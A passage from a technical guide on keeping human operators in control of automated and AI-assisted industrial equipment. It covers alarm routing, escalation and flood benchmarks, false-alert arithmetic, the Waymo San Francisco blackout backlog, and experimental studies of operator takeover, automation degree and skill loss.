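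Engineers should also test operators in a simulator with proposals that are wrong in different ways, including some that do more than the notice announces, since the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed those most often. The engineers can count how many wrong proposals the operators stop, and can also ask them which mode the compressor is in. If operators regularly name the wrong mode, the engineers need to change the display before the machine enters service.

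Tests during service must be gentle enough to repeat. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible for users to test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed. The crew can occasionally use the emergency stop instead of the normal stop for a planned shutdown, to check the whole chain down to the breaker. To test the cancel button, the software can announce a harmless 1% speed change for the operator to veto. Running this drill occasionally without warning also gives the plant real response times for setting its veto windows.

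Engineers should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the software, the network or the screens. A retrained model may use the same override but send commands more often or in a different pattern. If slow-down notices increase from one a week to ten a day, the operator may no longer have time to read each one, even though the override button still works.

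## Routing notifications to people who can act

A cancel button doesn't help if the 02:11 notice about the compressor goes to a technician who isn't authorized to change its speed, or if it reaches the operator along with forty other notices. After the detector raises an alert, software and plant procedures determine whether to combine it with others, how urgent it is, who receives it, and what happens if nobody answers.

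### Grouping, ranking and addressing

One worn bearing can set off five alerts, from two vibration probes, a thermometer, the motor's current meter and the fault detector. Software can combine them into a single notice with the earliest alert on top, because it is often closest to the cause. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), covers both grouping and these "first-up" alarms. But grouping can hide a second fault. If the oil pressure drops while the bearing notice is open, software that groups by machine may add the new alert to that notice. A group should therefore sound again whenever a more urgent alert joins it.

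EEMUA's guide bases priority on how severe the consequence is and how soon it will occur. An invented version for the compressor might look like this:

| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 8 hours away | 30 minutes to 8 hours | Less than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted energy | Maintenance list | Low | Low |
| Damage to the machine | Low | Medium | High |
| Injury or loss of supply | Medium | High | High |

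At 02:11 the bearing is 35 hours from the shutdown limit, so the notice has low priority even though the machine is expensive. If the vibration starts to climb faster, the priority should rise even if the vibration has not reached a fixed limit.

The operator has less time than the table implies. Suppose the gas is warming slowly, as in the earlier example, and will reach its temperature limit in ten minutes. Slowing the shaft takes a minute to have an effect, and the readings reach the control room a minute late, which leaves eight minutes. If the operator needs two of them to check the readings and give the command, the system has six minutes to find someone who can act.

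The recipient must have the role, location and authority needed to act. The control-room operator can change the compressor's speed but needs a technician at the station to check whether a probe is loose, and the technician may not be allowed to change the speed. The software should therefore send the notice about the bearing to both, requesting a decision from the operator and an inspection from the technician, and each message should name the other recipient. The software also needs a current duty roster, or it may page someone whose shift has ended.

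Routing notifications to people who can act is harder at remote sites. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition of EEMUA's guide adds material on these sites, including problems with the telemetry link and the role of field staff in handling alarms.

### Acknowledgement and escalation

Acknowledging an alarm confirms that someone has seen it. This usually silences the horn and stops the flashing, but it doesn't fix the underlying fault, such as a worn bearing. The international standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022) treats acknowledging and responding as separate steps. In its timeline, an alarm goes from unacknowledged to acknowledged, the operator responds, and the measurement returns to normal. The standard divides the operator's work into detecting, diagnosing and responding.

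A plant should record when the operator acknowledges a notice, when the operator acts, and when the equipment responds. Suppose the operator acknowledges the notice at 02:12, orders the slow-down at 02:15, and the vibration falls at 02:17. If the log contains only the first time, it would look the same for an operator who silenced the horn and then took a phone call. A second timer should start at the acknowledgement and raise the alarm again if it runs out before the operator has acted or recorded a reason for waiting.

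*Escalation* passes an unanswered alarm to the next person. If the system has six minutes to find someone, two-minute timers let it try three people in turn. If each has a 90% chance of answering within two minutes, independently of the others, all three fail to answer once in 1,000 alarms. With a five-minute timer, the second person would have only one minute to answer, and the third would never be alerted.

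The three people's chances of answering an alarm are rarely independent. If they all rely on a single communication link that is down 1% of the time, about 11 alarms in 1,000 go unanswered, and adding a fourth person hardly changes that. Calling all three at once is faster, but each may assume that another has taken charge, so everyone's screen should show the first person to accept as the alarm's owner. When the six minutes are up, the station should slow the compressor automatically.

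### Alarm rates and floods

An operator can follow this procedure for a few alarms an hour but not for a few a minute. According to Emerson (2016), a supplier of control systems, the first widely circulated benchmarks for alarm rates in the chemical industries appeared in the 1999 edition of EEMUA's guide. The guide's fourth edition came out in November 2024. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the current, second edition, and ISA has begun work on a third. The IEC adopted the standard as IEC 62682, whose second edition dates from December 2022.

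The benchmarks that engineers commonly quote from this family of documents apply to one operator:

| Measure | Common benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average rate that is probably acceptable | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes, or roughly 150 a day |
| Highest average rate that is manageable | About 2 in 10 minutes, or roughly 300 a day |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% |
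| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

Exact wording and figures vary between documents and editions, so a plant that has to prove compliance needs the numbers from the edition that applies to it. The benchmarks come from industrial experience, and one alarm every ten minutes may still be too many if each takes fifteen minutes to diagnose.

An *alarm flood* is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than the operator can deal with them, often from a single cause. If the compressor's motor drive trips, the flow, the outlet pressure, the oil pressure and the next station's inlet pressure can all cross their limits within a minute. British investigators found that operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, which had conventional automation, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA's guide includes a summary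 of the accident.

An operator who gets 100 alarms a day is well within the benchmark for the daily average, even if 80 of them come in the same ten minutes. IEC 62682 therefore lists peak rates and floods as separate measures from the average. It also covers *chattering* alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, and *stale* alarms, which stay on for so long that people stop noticing them. A vibration that hovers around 7 millimetres per second could produce hundreds of alarms in a night. Engineers can prevent most of them with a *deadband*, so that the alarm comes on at 7 and clears only below 6.5, or with a short delay.

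### Shelving and suppression

Operators and engineers can also hide alarms, and IEC 62682 treats three ways of doing so separately:

- An operator *shelves* an alarm for a limited time, for example because a technician is already dealing with it.
- Logic written in advance *suppresses* an alarm while it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a compressor that is switched off.
- Maintenance staff take an alarm *out of service* under a formal procedure, perhaps to replace its sensor.

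None of these bypasses the safety instrumented system. If the operator shelves the vibration alarm set at 7 millimetres per second, the system still stops the shaft at 11. But the operator loses the earlier warning and may first learn of the problem from the shutdown.

Like a bypass, shelving is risky when people forget about it. Suppose an operator shelves the bearing alert at 02:20 for eight hours and the shift changes at 06:00. The new operator then watches the machine for more than four hours with that alert hidden. IEC 62682 provides for displays of shelved alarms, records of shelving and a review at shift changes. It also covers monitoring for unauthorized suppression, which can show that operators found an alarm useless and suppressed it themselves.

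Automatic suppression has a different weakness, because it depends on the software having the correct plant state. If a faulty contact indicates that a running compressor has stopped, the logic hides the compressor's low-flow alarm even though it may be close to surge. The logic should confirm the state against a second signal, such as the motor's current.

### Why most alerts can be false

A fault detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's detector checks 200 machines every hour, for a total of 4,800 checks a day, and a fault is present in 1 check in 10,000. The detector flags 95% of the faults (its *sensitivity*) and 1% of the checks on healthy machines (its *false-positive rate*).

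On an average day there are 0.48 faults, of which the detector flags 0.46. It also flags 1% of about 4,800 healthy checks, which is 48. The company therefore gets 48 false alerts a day and one true alert roughly every two days. The share of alerts that are real is

*s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of checks with a fault. Here it comes to 0.94%. The detector is wrong about only 1 check in 100, but healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 9,999 to 1.

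If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, the false ones would take up a full eight-hour shift every day. They would also use up about a third of one operator's 150 alarms a day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the detector to miss more faults. The number of additional missed faults depends on how far apart the detector's scores for healthy and faulty machines are. The table is calculated on the assumption that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to give the detector's original error rates. It also shows the effect of adding a second test, with the same error rates, that runs only after the first raises an alert.

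| Arrangement | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share that are real | Faults missed per year, of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 9 |
| Threshold raised until *f* is 0.1% | 4.8 | 0.39 | 7.5% | 33 |
| Threshold raised until *f* is 0.01% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 37% | 70 |
| Second test, independent errors | 0.48 | 0.43 | 47% | 17 |
| Second test that repeats a fifth of the false alerts | 9.6 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 17 |

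An independent second test removes as many false alerts as the highest threshold and misses 17 faults a year instead of 70. Independence matters because a second test that reads the same loose probe, or a second model trained on the same data, will often repeat the error, as in the last row.

A second test also takes time. Waiting for the next hourly check is fine for a bearing with 35 hours left, but not for gas that will overheat in ten minutes. But the table may overstate the number of missed faults, since a fault missed at one check is often still there an hour later.

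An alert that is real less than 1% of the time can still deserve a response. With the compressor costs used earlier, slowing the machine is worthwhile once the probability of failure exceeds 0.56%, and here it is 0.94% if every fault would lead to failure. But slowing machines 48 times a day at 5,000 each would cost 240,000 a day, so the company would do much better to spend ten minutes checking each alert first. A maintenance planner can do these checks from a list during the day, and the control-room operator should get only the alerts that still look real after the check or that can't wait for one.

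### How people respond to false alarms and misses

CISA and its partner agencies warn that alarm errors from AI systems can distract operators, add to their mental load and lead them to make mistakes.

In an experiment published in 1995 by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, people worked on a task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, so they ignored most of the alarms in the 25% condition. Most of the others followed an all-or-nothing strategy.

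With the detector above, this habit of *probability matching* would lead operators to answer 0.94% of alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would respond to only one or two of the 166 true alerts it sends each year. The experiment does not support extrapolating that far below 25%, and trained operators who risk losing a compressor may well check more often than volunteers in a laboratory. They can also use other evidence to choose which alerts to answer.

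False alarms and misses affect people differently. In a study published in 2007 by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, people did a tracking task by hand while an automatic aid monitored gauges for them. Those whose aid was prone to misses mainly trusted its silence less and looked at the gauges more often. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms also trusted its silence less, but they were less willing to respond to its alarms as well, and their overall performance suffered more.

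That result supports high thresholds but doesn't show how high to set them. In the laboratory, a miss lowered a score, whereas one of the 70 faults missed at the highest threshold in the table might destroy a machine. The result more strongly supports adding a second test, which reduces false alarms with fewer misses than raising the threshold.

### A competition with an attention budget

Software can also learn to limit its warnings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition with 100 participants in which software agents ran a simulated electricity grid and had to warn an operator when they were about to fail.

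The grid was a third of a standard test network. Each agent operated it through 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps, rerouting power or changing power stations' output. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a heavily loaded line for several hours. The run ended if any customer lost power.

Marot and colleagues represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget refilled at 1.5 points a day. The agent could not send an alarm when the budget was below 1 point. In the long run, this allowed one alarm every 16 hours. The limit was far below the 150 alarms a day in the industrial benchmarks because each alarm was meant to start a detailed study by the operator.

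The agent also had to say which of three regions was in trouble. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. For each week, the alarm score was:

- 100 if there was no blackout;
- 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| ÷ 25) × *F* if a valid alarm came *m* minutes before the blackout, where *F* was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one;
- −200 if a blackout came without a valid alarm.

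The published results don't quite fit this formula. It gives a score of 27 for an alarm 20 minutes ahead in the wrong region, but the published score is 42.7. All the listed scores fit if the fraction |35 − *m*| ÷ 25 is squared, which reduces the penalty for alarms that are slightly early or late.

The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid 70%. The winner scored 57.45 and the runner-up 47.63. Both got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4. Most of the missed blackouts happened soon after an important line was lost, and the alarm came only ten minutes ahead. According to the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region.

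The winner sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day against the runner-up's 0.78. Its alarm budget was below 1 point only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. It searched up to four steps ahead for a series of actions that would relieve an overload, and warned the operator only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more directly to overloads. In one week it used up its budget on alarms that came too early, the last of them 75 minutes before the blackout.

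In a separate test, Marot and colleagues gave two agents a simple rule that sends an alarm if one line is out and another is overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 runs for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 of 24 for an agent that tried to fix problems itself. The second agent resolved some of the overloads, so the alarms about them were wasted and used up the budget. When the researchers added a simulation of further line failures, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A learned controller on the compressor would raise the same difficulty, because a useful warning has to predict which problems the controller can't solve.

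No operator took part in the competition. The budget was based on the assumption that every alarm was equally tiring and that attention recovered at a steady rate. Agents earned points for a valid alarm whether or not a person could have prevented the blackout in the time left. The competition therefore tested how well the agents could predict their own failures. They were only modestly good at this, since even the winner gave no useful warning before 3 of its 8 blackouts.

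### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

The attention budget limited one agent's demands on one operator. When hundreds of machines share a small group of people, a single event can leave all the machines needing help at once. This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. The checks had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed.

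Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo treated the number of stoppages as confidential. Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, without notable trouble for the cars. At about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

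Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops were due to ordinary traffic and did not happen at dark signals.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car. Its account of a hearing in March 2026 describes consequences that are not in the filing. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

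The power cut also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), he wrote at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, and his first messages got a thumbs-up emoji in reply. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations had been clear since before 7 and that her team had been supposed to tell him. The emoji confirmed receipt, but the mayor did not learn that the cars were gone until more than an hour after they had been cleared.

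Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, however, because the cars' default action was to wait in an intersection until someone answered, which was a bad choice that evening. The company could have changed that default in software or stopped sending cars into the area once the lights went out.

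Waymo has since made both kinds of change. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. According to its director of product management, cars notified of a regional outage don't need to contact an assistant at each dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). These descriptions come from Waymo itself, and another large power cut would test how well the changes work.

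### Staffing for simultaneous requests

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At a hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or to say how long cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how many assistants would have been enough. An average would be a poor guide to how many are needed.

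Suppose 300 machines each send a request every three hours, and an assistant takes one minute to answer. That is 100 requests an hour, which keeps 1.7 assistants busy. With five on duty, only about 3% of requests have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes the machines send their requests independently.

A power cut makes all 300 machines stop after every ten minutes of running, send a request and wait for an answer. Five assistants can together answer five requests a minute, so each machine gets one answer every 60 minutes. Each machine therefore runs for 10 minutes of every hour and stands still for 50, and at any moment 250 of the 300 are standing still.

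| Assistants on duty | Time from request to answer | Machines standing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | 250 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 200 |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 30 | Just over 1 minute | About 30 |

Doubling the staff from five to ten still leaves two thirds of the fleet stopped. The company would need about 30 assistants for an event that may happen once a year, while fewer than two are busy on an ordinary day. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for such failures. Backup staff would help if they could start within minutes, but most of the harm would be done after an hour.

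Reducing the number of requests works faster. If one message about the power cut lets the machines run for two hours between requests, the same five assistants are busy only half the time. Grouping requests has a similar effect, because an assistant who has confirmed that a particular light is dark could answer for every car that arrives there. The order in which assistants answer also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing the gridlock could mean freeing particular cars first. Assistants who answer requests in the order they come in may spend time on a car that can't move anyway.

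At a pipeline company where each operator supervises dozens of compressors, a dip in grid voltage, a heatwave or a faulty software update can trigger alerts at every station within minutes. The company should list these shared causes, estimate how many requests each would produce, and compare that number with how many the smallest night shift can answer. For requests beyond the shift's capacity, the machines need a default that stays safe for as long as the queue lasts. Slowing to 70% would work for most compressors, provided that the next stations can cope if all of them reduce supply at once.

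## Experiments on operators who supervise automation

A notice to the right person helps only if that person responds correctly and in time. Researchers can test this safely in a simulator. Most such experiments use conventional automation, and many study students or drivers instead of control-room staff. A recent trial in a simulated chemical plant comes closer to the compressor operator's job, because some participants received advice from software that included a learned model.

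### The formaldehyde-plant trial

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four control-room designs on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and the others included PhD candidates and some professors (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The volunteers watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes.

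The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, and each group's design changed one thing from the previous group's:

- Group 1 saw every alarm in white and looked up procedures in a paper booklet.
- Group 2 used the same booklet, but the alarms appeared in yellow, orange or red according to priority.
- Group 3 kept the colours and read the procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 also had a box with advice from an AI system.

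The advice described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) came from two models. The first, a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge, detected the fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, calculated the exact setting for the control. The software displayed this setting only if it fell within a range that the first model supported, and otherwise displayed the range. Participants had to make every change by hand, so the software had only the lowest of the four grades of authority, "advise".

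Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order:

1. The automatic control of the methanol tank's pressure fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out and the pressure drops, so the participant has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly and adjust the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant can repair it, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

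*Reaction time* ran from the start of the fault until the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual. Unlike takeover time, it could end before the participant did anything effective, since a participant could switch to manual quickly and then choose a bad setting. *Recovery time*, which the researchers measured only for the first two faults, ended when the low-pressure alarm cleared.

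### Faster reactions without fewer errors

The analysis covered 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it. The table lists the main differences with a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added support had no effect.

| Support added | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
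|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm colours | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer errors, reactor stable for longer, settings further from the procedure |
| Procedures on screen | Earlier final adjustment | Fewer very good and fewer poor results | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

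AI advice clearly made people faster on the two simpler faults. Part of the gain probably came from earlier warning, since times were measured from the start of the fault and the software could flag it before an alarm did. A conventional detector that warned equally early might have produced some of the same gain.

AI advice made no significant difference to the error rate in any of the three faults. In the first, almost everyone succeeded without it, which left little room for improvement. In the second, the consequences were milder with the advice, on a scale from a safe tank, through air leaking in, to shutdown and implosion. In the third, an alarm flood, participants with the advice acknowledged more alarms but did not otherwise do measurably better.

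Amazu and colleagues report that the AI group recovered faster from all three faults, but they have no recovery times for the third. They also contradict themselves about the first fault, saying both that the group with screen procedures had more alarms and that it had fewer. The difference in alarms was not significant.

The article also wrongly presents the longer response times with coloured alarms as a drawback. In the flood, "response time" meant how long a participant kept acting before the reactor temperature spiked, so a longer time was better. By this measure, the AI group did slightly worse than the group before it, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

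The three comparisons involved 96 statistical tests. If none of the supports had worked, about five tests would still have come out significant by chance. A strict correction for this lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0005. The faster reactions and recoveries with AI advice meet this threshold, but the lower error rate with coloured alarms (*p* = 0.034) does not. Colouring alarms by priority is cheap and fits what alarm standards already recommend, so a plant could reasonably do it on this evidence. The trial gives weaker support for claims about how many errors the colouring prevents.

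### Two models of the same participants

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to predict who would succeed. The models give different rankings of the four designs in the alarm flood:

| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

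In the Bayesian network, paper procedures with coloured alarms worked best, and adding screens and AI advice made things worse, whereas in the logistic regression every addition helped. The logistic regression treated the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards steady improvement from each group to the next. The Bayesian network did not require this assumption, so its ranking deserves more weight.

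Even so, the groups were small. In the first model, the gap between groups 1 and 2 corresponds to about seven people, and the gap between groups 3 and 4 to about one. The direct test of errors between groups 3 and 4 gave *p* = 0.176, much lower than a one-person difference would produce, so the model does not closely match the actual counts. The trial can't establish whether AI advice helps or harms during a flood.

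Reaction time did not help to predict success in either model, so the measure that AI advice improved had little to do with whether participants saved the plant. For the compressor, a fast switch to manual would be poor evidence that an operator can handle the fault. The engineers should also check what happens to the bearing or the gas temperature afterwards.

The strongest predictors of success or failure were which fault occurred and the number of alarms. Alarms were counted over the whole run, and a plant in trouble sets off more of them, so a high count may be a result of failure as well as a cause. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the runs correctly, but by its own estimates, guessing "success" for the first two faults and "failure" for the third would have been right about 82% of the time. A control room would also need the prediction during the fault, before the final alarm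 count is known.

### Whether operators still understood the plant

The paper by Abbas and colleagues reports on 47 participants, some with AI advice and some without. They are almost certainly groups 3 and 4 of the same trial, because the plant, the three faults and the two screen designs are the same, and the paper refers readers to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, for details of the data. That article describes the 92 people in four groups. Abbas and colleagues don't state the overlap outright, and their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48, not 47. Their results should still count as a second analysis of the same trial, not as independent confirmation.

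This analysis adds measurements of workload, attention and *situation awareness* (how well a person understands what the plant is doing and what will happen next). Participants with AI advice reported less workload. Eye-tracking glasses showed they looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. They acted faster and more accurately, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Their situation awareness scores were lower, although the paper's abstract states that awareness increased.

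*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also warns that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the software's guidance. That explanation is plausible, but one of the two awareness measures asked the groups different questions. Participants without AI advice had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while those with it had to say what the software's suggestion was about. The researchers also asked the questions right after certain actions instead of at set times, so participants answered at different moments. The other measure was a self-rating, which depends on how well people judge their own understanding.

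In the alarm flood, participants had trouble following the advice. The learned model's solution for the reactor required constant, abrupt changes to a setting, and people could not copy the numbers fast enough. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software act by itself in such cases or leaving the problem to the operator. An automatic fallback controller would be a third option. A person who has to type in a rapidly changing number relays the software's settings to the valve slowly and unreliably.

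The trial also did not test overriding, because the researchers treated the software's suggestions as ideal and participants did best by obeying them. An operator who must overrule a learned controller must instead notice that a usually good suggestion is wrong. An older experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarize has a similar limit. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students software that identified the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant, and errors and decision times each fell by 25%.

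### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers have tested the switch from watching to acting far more often in automated driving than in control rooms. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time, most of them done in driving simulators. Mean takeover times in these studies averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. They were also faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. Equipment operators rarely have that advantage, because their last real takeover may have been months ago.

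An average response time is also the wrong figure for setting a limit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no urgency. When they had nothing else to do, half of them responded within about 4.6 seconds, but the slowest took almost 26. Suppose an engineer used the 2.7-second average for the compressor whose gas heats up by 0.5 °C per second. With 2 seconds between checks and 6 seconds for the shaft to slow, the takeover would have to begin by about 145 °C. If the operator then took 26 seconds, the gas would exceed its 150 °C limit by more than 11 °C.

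The drivers also had an easier job, because they already knew how to brake and steer and could see the road in front of them. A compressor operator has to find out which machine is in trouble and whether the readings are right. Many driving studies also measure only the time until the first brake or steering input. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

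### The Volvo test-track study

Takeover-time studies usually include a request to take over. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published three test-track experiments in which drivers received no request and had to realize for themselves that the car would not act. The 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

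Some drivers received reminders to supervise whenever their attention lapsed, and these kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers also explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

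Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they expected it to deal with the object. Being on a test track may have strengthened that expectation, since people may assume that the organizers would not let them crash into anything dangerous. The study did not show how drivers behave after months with such a car, when they may have learned its limits or come to trust it more.

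The result suggests that supervision shouldn't be measured by attention alone. A control room could require its operator to press a button every ten minutes, or use a camera to check that the operator is facing the screen. Neither check would show whether the operator knows which faults the learned controller can't handle. A notice such as "the controller is not correcting this temperature rise" would address the mistaken expectation directly.

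### Degrees of automation

The Volvo drivers had highly capable automation and responded poorly when it failed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to see whether this pattern is general. They ranked automation by *degree*, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing the action, or does more within a stage.

As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload fell somewhat. But when the automation failed, performance was worse with more automation, and people understood the situation less well. Researchers nicknamed this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

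If the compressor's fault detector displays only a score, the operator has to think about the bearing before deciding what to do. If the software instead displays "slow to 70%", the operator can accept that decision without thinking about the bearing, and then knows less about the machine's condition when a decision is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) disputed that the trade-off carries over to real control rooms, arguing that most of the evidence came from simple laboratory tasks, often with students. In their own experiment, professional operators worked in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator with different degrees of automation, and the trade-off did not appear. Licensed operators have years of training and work in crews with written procedures, which could protect them when automation fails.

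Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment was not a proper test because the degree of automation had made no difference to routine performance. The experiment therefore could not show whether a benefit in routine operation leads to worse performance after a failure. The reply is fair, but it does not supply the missing evidence from professionals. A plant should therefore not assume that either side's result applies to it. It can run its own operators through the same failure twice in a simulator, once with the software choosing actions and once with it only displaying its analysis, varying the order between operators.

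The formaldehyde trial tested only the first half of the pattern, how operators perform when the automation works correctly. Advice that selected the next action made routine recoveries faster, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. Nobody knows how the same participants would have done if the software had been right in the first two faults and then given them a wrong setting in the third.

### Loss of manual skill

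In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly after automation fails. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the automation can't, which is often the hardest part.

She argues that manual control skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may become an inexperienced one. When the operator must take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual. She also argues that knowledge of the process comes from using it and seeing the results. The first generation of operators to supervise an automated plant may still have this knowledge from running it by hand, but the next generation will not.

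Bainbridge also described a separate problem with short-term knowledge. Operators who run a process by hand build up a picture of its present state and what it will do next. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture and must make decisions with minimal information until there is time to form one. Simulator practice can preserve general skill, but it doesn't show the operator how a particular compressor has behaved over the past few hours. Trend displays and a short list of recent automatic actions would help provide that information.

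Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence, since conventional autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with little recent practice flew less precisely, and recent practice mattered more for fine control than flight training many years earlier.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even though many reported little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Sixteen pilots are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but the study suggests that practising hand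 movements alone is not enough. Similarly, a compressor operator who can still set the speed by hand may have forgotten how to tell a worn bearing from a loose probe.

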